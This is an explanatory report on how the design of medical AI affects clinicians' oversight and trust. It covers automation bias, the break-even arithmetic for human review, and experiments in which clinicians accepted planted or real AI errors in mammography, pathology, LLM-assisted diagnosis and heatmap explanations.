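# How the Design of Medical AI Affects Clinicians' Oversight and Trust

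## What does it take for a clinician to oversee an AI system?

Medical AI systems turn data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart recording, blood results or the talk in a consulting room, into something a clinician can use. Clinicians are the physicians, nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who make decisions about patients' care. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey, 81% of physicians said they use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Much of that use is for reading and paperwork. According to the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 39% of physicians use AI for summaries of medical research, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 19% for draft replies to patients' messages and 17% for help with diagnosis. The 1,692 respondents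 took part voluntarily, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, so keen users may be over-represented.

Most of these tools have the same safeguard, a clinician who reviews the output before it affects the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

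Human oversight is a clinician's ability to notice that an AI output is wrong and to prevent or correct its effect. A hospital can require a signature on every output without giving anyone that ability. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns about nominal checkpoints that satisfy a procedure but may barely change the algorithm's influence on care. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Their framework also covers oversight of many outputs at once, such as a safety officer watching for a slow decline in accuracy across many scans. This can protect future patients, but only the clinician can help the patient whose scan is being read.

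### What the clinician has to check

The output can take several forms. A risk score is a number, such as an inpatient's estimated probability of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert calls for the clinician's attention. For example, AI Consult, the system tested in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), gives a green, yellow or red response to parts of a visit, such as the history the clinician has taken. Software can also mark an image, for instance by highlighting the regions of a head CT scan that may contain fresh bleeding. Other systems suggest a diagnosis. In the experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), the suggested diagnosis for a recorded heart sound was a single word, "normal" or "abnormal".

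Drafted text is the form that became common most recently. It usually comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. An everyday example is a draft reply to a patient's portal message, which a nurse or doctor edits and sends. Another is the ward-round note that "ambient" software writes from the bedside conversation.

Real products combine these forms of output. The head CT tool that Gaube and colleagues use as their example highlights regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. But the forms leave the clinician with quite different jobs. A clinician who sees a sepsis score of 30% still has to decide what to do next, while one who is given a finished note only has to find what is wrong with it.

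### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. The idea began in aviation, where the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described people using a machine's output instead of looking carefully themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error that this bias causes in medicine. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as treating a patient for a bleed because the software marked a harmless calcium deposit as one. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as passing over a bleed that was visible on the scan. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, since there is no output to question.

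Complacency, a problem closely related to automation bias, is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both problems, which earlier authors had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Clinicians often work under these conditions during a hospital shift. Parasuraman and Manzey also used the phrase "learned carelessness" for cases where someone skips a check, nothing bad follows, and skipping it becomes a habit.

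Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. Automation bias is one explanation for overreliance, but a clinician can also follow wrong advice after weighing it carefully, because the case is hard.

To observe either one, a researcher needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Where that first answer and the advice differ in correctness, there are four outcomes:

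| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI. So if a hospital log showed that doctors agreed with a tool 92% of the time, that figure would not measure reliance, because the doctors might have decided most of those cases the same way without the tool.

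For answers on a scale there is a finer measure. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has seen, and researchers often quantify the pull of advice as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist judges that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's figure, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of zero means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues note that averaging one's own estimate with good, independent advice is generally rational, so a weight of 0.5 is not in itself a mistake. It becomes a problem when the pathologist gives bad advice the same weight.

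### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" to mean reliance as well, which causes confusion. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) makes the standard distinction. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two through a chain taken from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Presumably the reverse also happens, and a clinician who distrusts a tool may follow it because they don't have the ten minutes it would take to check.

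The two therefore need separate measurements. Schlicker and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5 after every fifth heart sound, and also recorded how participants classified each sound.

Lee and See argued that trust should match a system's capability, not simply increase. They cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust, or trust that exceeds what the system can do. The crew trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust, which falls short of the system's capability, is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of to the system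 as a whole.

In patient care, calibrated trust means trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Suppose a radiologist knows that a tool is right 90% of the time and trusts it at exactly that level on every scan. That trust matches the tool's average accuracy, but it doesn't help the radiologist find the 10% of scans that the tool gets wrong.

### Four conditions for oversight

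Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that to oversee an AI system, a person needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to do the job properly. The design of a medical AI system can affect whether a clinician meets these requirements.

1. The clinician can detect the error. A misspelt drug name is easy to see. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, describes errors that are not, such as a drafted plan to review a glaucoma patient in six months. The interval looks sensible unless the reader remembers that this patient is unreliable with treatment and needs a review in three. The design choices that bear on detection are the form of the output, any display of the system's uncertainty, and explanations, meaning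 anything shown to justify an output, such as a heatmap, similar past cases or written reasoning.

2. The clinician has evidence independent of the AI. Someone checking a mark on a CT scan can look at the scan. Someone checking a drafted note needs the conversation it came from, or a good memory of it, because no amount of rereading the note will reveal what the software left out. The clinician's own judgement is evidence too, and it loses independence if the AI's answer comes first, since people then notice the facts that fit it. Designers can act on this by linking a draft to its source, or by changing the order. In an AI-first workflow the clinician sees the AI's answer before recording one, and in a clinician-first workflow only afterwards. Having to answer first is an example of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. Sterz and colleagues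 note that people like such systems less.

3. The clinician has time. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested leaned more on the AI when they were working against the clock, though earlier laboratory studies of time pressure disagree about its direction. AHRQ points to an awkward fact here: hospitals buy many of these tools to save clinicians' time, and thorough checking spends it again. The relevant choices are how many outputs need a check, how long they are, and what share of alerts are correct (their positive predictive value). Selective prediction, where the AI withholds its output on cases it is likely to get wrong, also changes how much there is to review.

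4. The clinician can override at bearable cost. There has to be a way to reject the output, and the rejection has to make a difference. Sterz and colleagues call controls without any real effect "pseudo-options". Cost can also be social or administrative. A duty to justify one's decisions may make people more attentive, but a clinician who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. So it matters whether rejecting takes one click or a written reason, and whether the system waits for approval or has already acted.

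Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. An override button does not help a clinician who cannot see the error, and a clinician who sees the error may still be unable to stop an order that has already gone out. Sterz and colleagues also warn of a role conflict when the overseer is the person using the system to get the work done. Most clinicians are in this position, and interface design won't easily remove the conflict.

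### When does checking improve on the AI alone?

Even if all four conditions hold to a reasonable degree, review may not improve the decisions, and a little arithmetic shows why.

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician overseeing it accepts right advice 95% of the time and corrects wrong advice 40% of the time. The clinician accepts 855 of the 900 right outputs and rejects the other 45. Of the 100 wrong outputs, the clinician corrects 40. That makes 855 + 40 = 895 correct decisions, five fewer than if nobody had checked.

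In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the share of right answers that the clinician overrides, and *c* the share of wrong answers that the clinician corrects. The accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This beats *a* only if the repairs outnumber the losses, (1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*, which rearranges to

*c* > *o* × *a* / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.05, the clinician has to correct more than 0.05 × 9 = 45% of the AI's errors to improve on the AI's accuracy. The 9 is *a*/(1 − *a*), the number of right answers per wrong one, which rises steeply as the AI improves.

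| AI accuracy | Share of errors the clinician must correct, if overriding 5% of right answers | Highest override rate that can break even, if the clinician corrects every error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 12% | 43% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 98% | Impossible | 2% |

An AI system that is 98% accurate gives 49 right answers for each wrong one. A clinician who catches every error improves on its accuracy only if they override fewer than about 2% of the right answers. A clinician who catches 40% of the errors must override fewer than roughly 0.8%.

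Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derived a closely related condition. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, and the final answer never changes when the two agree, then the team is more accurate than either member alone exactly when the clinician's overrides are right more often than wrong. They checked this on seven clinical datasets in which clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. In four of the seven, the team was less accurate than the AI alone.

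In one of those four, radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They corrected 203 of its 306 errors, about two-thirds, but ended up wrong on 249 of the 1,242 cases where it had been right, so accuracy fell to 77%. The endoscopists who diagnosed bowel lesions on video with a real AI tool corrected only 42% of its errors and lost 5.5% of its right answers, rates close to those of the clinician in the worked example. But this AI was right only 73% of the time, and their review raised accuracy to 80%, above the 77% they managed unaided. Similar checking behaviour can therefore improve accuracy when the AI is weak and reduce it when the AI is strong.

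In all four failed datasets, clinicians who were right at first mostly kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong. The larger loss came from clinicians who were wrong at first and kept their answer although the AI's was right. This is underreliance, perhaps encouraged by having to commit to an answer first. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less ready to correct it, but the counts don't obviously support that interpretation.

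Whether such a result counts as failed oversight depends on the standard. Gaube and colleagues list three standards of increasing difficulty: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where the clinician and AI together do better than either alone. Schlicker and colleagues offer two tests. The stricter one requires the pair to outperform the AI alone, and the other requires it to do at least as well as the clinician alone. Their participants, physicians and final-year medical students, initially failed the stricter test, since about 81% of their answers were correct when they worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time. Physicians who reviewed the work of a diagnostic AI in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) did not reliably improve its diagnoses either.

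The 45% break-even threshold assumes that overriding right advice always produces a wrong answer. This is true by definition for a yes-or-no question, but not for a drafted message, because a nurse can rewrite a good reply into another good reply. If half of the overrides of right advice still produce acceptable answers, the threshold drops to 22.5%.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) relaxes the assumption in another way, by including the clinician's own accuracy, *p*. If the clinician follows the AI in a share *R* of cases and otherwise decides alone, the expected error is *R*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*). Because *R* is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of *a* and *p*, and it can exceed *a* only if the clinician is more accurate than the AI. A less accurate clinician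 can still improve on the AI's accuracy, but only by overriding it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

This is why Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person must pick out a signal from noise. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, here the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the general readiness to object. Urging clinicians to be more sceptical makes them readier to object, which raises both *c* and *o*. When the AI is accurate, this can easily make decisions worse.

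These calculations count every mistake equally, but some medical mistakes do more harm than others. If the 40 errors the clinician corrected in the worked example were missed brain bleeds, and the 45 the clinician introduced were unnecessary second scans, few people would want to give up the review to get five more correct answers.

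## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice from an AI?

Review by a clinician improves on an accurate AI only if the clinician corrects a large share of its errors. Researchers estimate that share by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. Some make up the errors themselves, and others pick cases that a real system got wrong. The main figures they report for how often clinicians accept wrong advice range from about 7% to about 80%, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers counted.

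### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The 80% comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, but which the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for grading breast images and guiding follow-up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

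| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The five radiologists in the last row averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

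The inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings, so the table doesn't show how much of this difference came from wrong advice. For example, if these radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. The two figures also come from different mammograms, which may not have been equally hard. When the AI was wrong, the group rated 80% of mammograms incorrectly, but some of those ratings may have differed from the AI's because the scale has several categories. The group therefore accepted at most 80% of the wrong suggestions.

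When the advice was correct (middle column), the three groups scored within three points of each other. A hospital that looked only at such cases could not tell which of its radiologists would perform well when the tool was wrong.

A later mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues (2026), described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, directly counted how often radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers took an AI's categories for 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of them by one step, the same share of planted errors as in Dratsch's 40 test cases. Six breast radiologists, who did not know about the changes, followed the wrong category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding and in 33.9% when they saw it only after a first reading. When the AI's answer came first, the most experienced readers followed the wrong category less often than the least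 experienced (30.0% against 41.7%), but each group had only two people, so the gap could easily be due to individual differences.

### The same scans with and without the AI

Measuring how many errors clinicians would have made without an AI requires the same person to read the same scan with and without it. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists read 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries twice, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, a commercial AI tool had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst).

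Without the AI, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 of these harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm. With the AI's false marks on screen, they did so for only 7 of 30 and asked for 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

Kim and colleagues needed the unaided readings to measure automation bias, because even without the AI, all three groups had some doubt about more than a third of the spots. If they had counted every doubtful rating as automation bias, they would have attributed a lot of it to a group that the false marks did not measurably affect. The tool also helped the inexperienced readers, raising the share of real aneurysms they detected from 69% to 100%.

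A false mark can lead to an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to study because researchers need cases where the system missed something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers a commercial AI tool had failed to flag. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the set without AI and then again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

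The eye-tracking results may partly explain the drop in sensitivity. On these cancers, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. The change is small for such a large drop in sensitivity, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

The same readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked. Their specificity on these cases, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in inexperienced readers. The readers here may have improved partly because the tool's low suspicion scores reassured them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool put three marks on a normal mammogram,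 but with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this mammogram without AI, and only two did with it.

The readers may also have called fewer women back in the second session, for whatever reason, which alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports the same pattern across a whole Swedish test set, where sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% with AI and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In both experiments everyone read without AI first, so neither can fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the set a second time.

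### Physicians with wrong advice from ChatGPT

Checking a suggested diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much longer than checking an aneurysm mark against a scan, which takes a few seconds. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, is the main evidence on how physicians handle such suggestions. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other half received the recommendations unmodified.

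The main outcome was a reasoning score. Under the scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each, their leading diagnosis and sensible next steps. Physicians given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

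The 14-point gap understates the harm in one respect, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the second group may never have seen an error.

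In another respect, the 14 points may overstate the harm from the errors. The control group also had advice from ChatGPT, so part of the gap could be help that the other group went without. Only a third group with no AI could have separated that help from the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues that did have a no-AI group. Its 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference well within chance. If sound advice did as little for the physicians in Pakistan, nearly all of the 14 points would be damage from the errors. The comparison is loose, though, because Goh's physicians had to prompt the model themselves, while Qazi's received finished recommendations.

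The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. It does show that the course was not enough to prevent automation bias. Qazi and colleagues later tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the first trial with a more basic objection, that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. To show that the AI itself mattered, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a group that got the same errors from another source, such as a colleague's referral letter. Sánchez cites an experiment that made a similar comparison by attributing the same wrong advice to an AI for some physicians and to a human expert for others. Diagnostic accuracy suffered about equally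 in both groups.

This objection seems right about the term. If automation bias means giving advice extra weight because a machine produced it, Qazi and colleagues did not demonstrate it. They did demonstrate overreliance, and a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient even if a colleague's advice could have caused the same mistake. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians have trouble telling good advice from bad regardless of its source, warning them about AI's failings won't help much, but making the advice easier to check might.

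### Pathologists who had already answered

Rosbach and colleagues, unlike Qazi and colleagues, first collected answers without AI help, asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a working AI's estimate on screen. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

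In 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 estimates, which is the low end of the range.

So on this test, the changes that crossed the threshold for sequencing did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates became more accurate overall, with the average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Both can be true because most improvements don't cross the threshold. If the true figure is 40%, a pathologist who moves from 60% to 50% halves the error without changing the decision about sequencing.

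Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour share vary a lot, and a pathologist who says 27% one week could well say 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment did not include a group that repeated the task unaided, which would have shown how often this happens.

The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, though these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference in frequency. Time pressure does seem to have made the errors larger, as the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's figure a little more weight under the countdown (0.54 compared with 0.48). Rosbach and colleagues add that a countdown may not be a good imitation of the time pressure pathologists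 face at work, which usually comes from having too many cases.

### Why the rates differ so much

The largest single reason the rates differ is that the studies used different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Pesapane and colleagues divided only by the cases where they had planted an error. Their radiologists followed 126 of 360 wrong categories, or 35%, but those 126 are only 10.5% of all 1,200 readings. Dratsch's 80% for inexperienced radiologists likewise becomes 24% as a share of all readings. Measured this way, the rates range from 7% to 24%, and the low end is consistent with the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues quote from an earlier review of several medical specialties.

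The share of all decisions in which clinicians accept wrong advice is useful for estimating total harm, but it is a poor measure of oversight because it falls whenever the AI improves, even if clinicians check nothing. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a clinician who accepts every output without looking will accept wrong advice in only 2% of decisions.

The other measures have weaknesses of their own.

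| What the researchers measure | Used by | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with right advice against accuracy with wrong advice | Dratsch and colleagues; Qazi and colleagues | Mixes the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice |
| Accuracy on the same cases, unaided and with wrong advice | Kim and colleagues; Taib and colleagues | Clinicians may change between sessions for other reasons |
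| Share of wrong suggestions that clinicians follow | Pesapane and colleagues | Can include clinicians who would have made the same error alone |
| Right answers that clinicians give up, as a share of all decisions | Rosbach and colleagues | Depends on how often the AI is wrong |
| Weight of advice | Rosbach and colleagues | Treats following good and bad advice alike |

The second row is probably the most informative for judging oversight, especially if the researchers vary the order of the sessions, as Kim and colleagues did. An easier option is to give each clinician a few cases without AI at the start. Jabbour and colleagues did this with 572 clinicians, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

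Differences in counting do not fully explain the variation, since rates also differ between groups within the same experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. Using the same cases for both kinds of estimate avoided comparing easy mammograms with hard ones. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Wrong estimates harmed early-stage residents' accuracy most on the cancers,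 where a falsely low estimate cut it from 92% to 48%.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median was 5 for the sensible estimates and 1 for the wrong ones, so their trust was very well calibrated. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. But the wrong estimates were crude errors that differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the written case contained the findings that contradicted them. The errors in Pesapane's study were off by one category, and even the most experienced readers followed about three in ten of them.

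*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. When the study's software suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.67% of the time. These percentages work out to four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so the result adds very little evidence.

Experience seems to help clinicians most when the AI shows them a false finding. Kim's very experienced radiologists ignored the false marks, but Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still lost almost half of their sensitivity when the tool marked nothing. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that experts can examine a false mark and reject it, but have no prompt to look harder when a mark is missing. Knowing medicine is also different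 from knowing how an AI fails. Digital Health Insights reports experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors.

More experienced clinicians may also be less willing to take advice of any kind. In the pathology experiment, each step up a four-step scale of experience was associated with a weight of advice about 0.06 lower, with good and bad advice counted together. An expert who discounts both equally accepts less wrong advice but also less correct advice.

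Whether clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice probably explains less of the variation in these rates than one might expect. The pathologists had already given an answer and rarely changed it, which fits the idea that a first answer protects people. But they had given it two weeks earlier and may not have remembered it. In Pesapane's experiment, where the first reading and the AI's answer came in the same session, an initial reading lowered the rate of accepting wrong advice by only about two percentage points.

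### From test cases to patients

Most of these experiments contain far more wrong advice than a usable product would give. The AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the Dratsch and Pesapane experiments, and in half of the cases for Qazi's second group. It isn't clear whether clinicians would catch more or fewer errors at work. Participants who keep seeing errors may become wary, in which case clinicians who rarely see one would catch fewer. But participants also know that no patient will suffer if they get a case wrong, and may check less than they would at work. *Do as AI say*, an earlier online experiment with physicians, acknowledges that a web-based tool captures little of the risk in a real decision, and that physicians' discussions about a patient are hard to recreate.

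Al-Bazzaz and colleagues give some idea of how much a test can change behaviour by itself. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers in the study's set. In the experiment, where half of the women had cancer, readers without AI caught 81%. This 20-point difference is more than three times the 6-point drop when the researchers added the AI.

Figures from actual care are scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites one from computer readings of heart recordings. Clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The quarter is a share of wrong readings, so it is comparable to Pesapane's 35% but not to the pathologists' 7%.

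Even a reliable acceptance rate would measure only part of the risk to patients. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians accept a third of its errors, about seven patients in every 1,000 get a wrong decision because of the AI. A vignette study can estimate the share of errors that clinicians accept, but the AI's error rate depends on the product and the hospital's patients. How many of those seven are harmed depends on whether someone catches the mistake, for example because a blood result doesn't fit or a second doctor looks at the scan.

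## Do explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors?

If clinicians accept wrong advice because they can't see what is wrong with it, showing them the reasons behind it might help. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But across the kinds of explanation in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

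Experiments on diagnosis also suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept correct advice, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice. The results vary with the kind of explanation and who reads it, and two of the largest experiments seem to contradict each other.

### Four kinds of explanation

A heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which regions of an image contributed most to the AI's score for a diagnosis. A clinician can use it to check whether the AI used a sensible part of the image, but not how it interpreted that part. A heatmap centred on a cloudy patch of lung looks the same whether the AI has correctly recognised pneumonia or mistaken something else for it. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, may highlight broad regions instead of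 precise structures, and that other methods can give quite different maps after tiny changes to the image.

Another approach is to show clinicians similar past cases to compare with the patient's image. The software turns each image into a long list of numbers, then searches a library for the images whose numbers are closest. A weakness is that the software may retrieve only images with the diagnosis the AI predicted, as it did in the experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). If the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the user saw three melanomas that resembled it but no harmless moles, even though some might have resembled it more.

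Written reasoning usually comes from an LLM. Doctors can check its factual claims. If the text says a mole has an irregular border, they can look at the border. But the text may not describe how the AI reached its answer. Xu's team used one model to make the diagnosis and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, to write the reasons. They gave GPT-4V the diagnosis, even when it was wrong, and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis and list only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V then wrote a short argument for whatever diagnosis the first model had made.

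An LLM can also list alternative diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a sentence or two on each. This resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to write and should remind the clinician of other possibilities, but it can't help with a disease that the LLM left off the list.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model with a systematic fault. They analyzed responses from 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who completed at least one case (AuntMinnieEurope reports 572, presumably an earlier count). The clinicians received the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of each patient with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia,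 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Each clinician did two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

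The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is wide enough that heatmaps might recover more than half of the loss or make it worse. Accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heatmaps when clinicians used the standard model, so even if the 2.3-point gain is real, it may have little to do with catching errors.

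This test was fairly favourable to explanations, because the heatmaps plainly showed the AI's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed colour over the bones had good reason to doubt the AI's method. But a faulty method can still produce the right diagnosis, so the heatmap could only prompt the clinician to work out the diagnosis from the X-ray and blood results.

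### Heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

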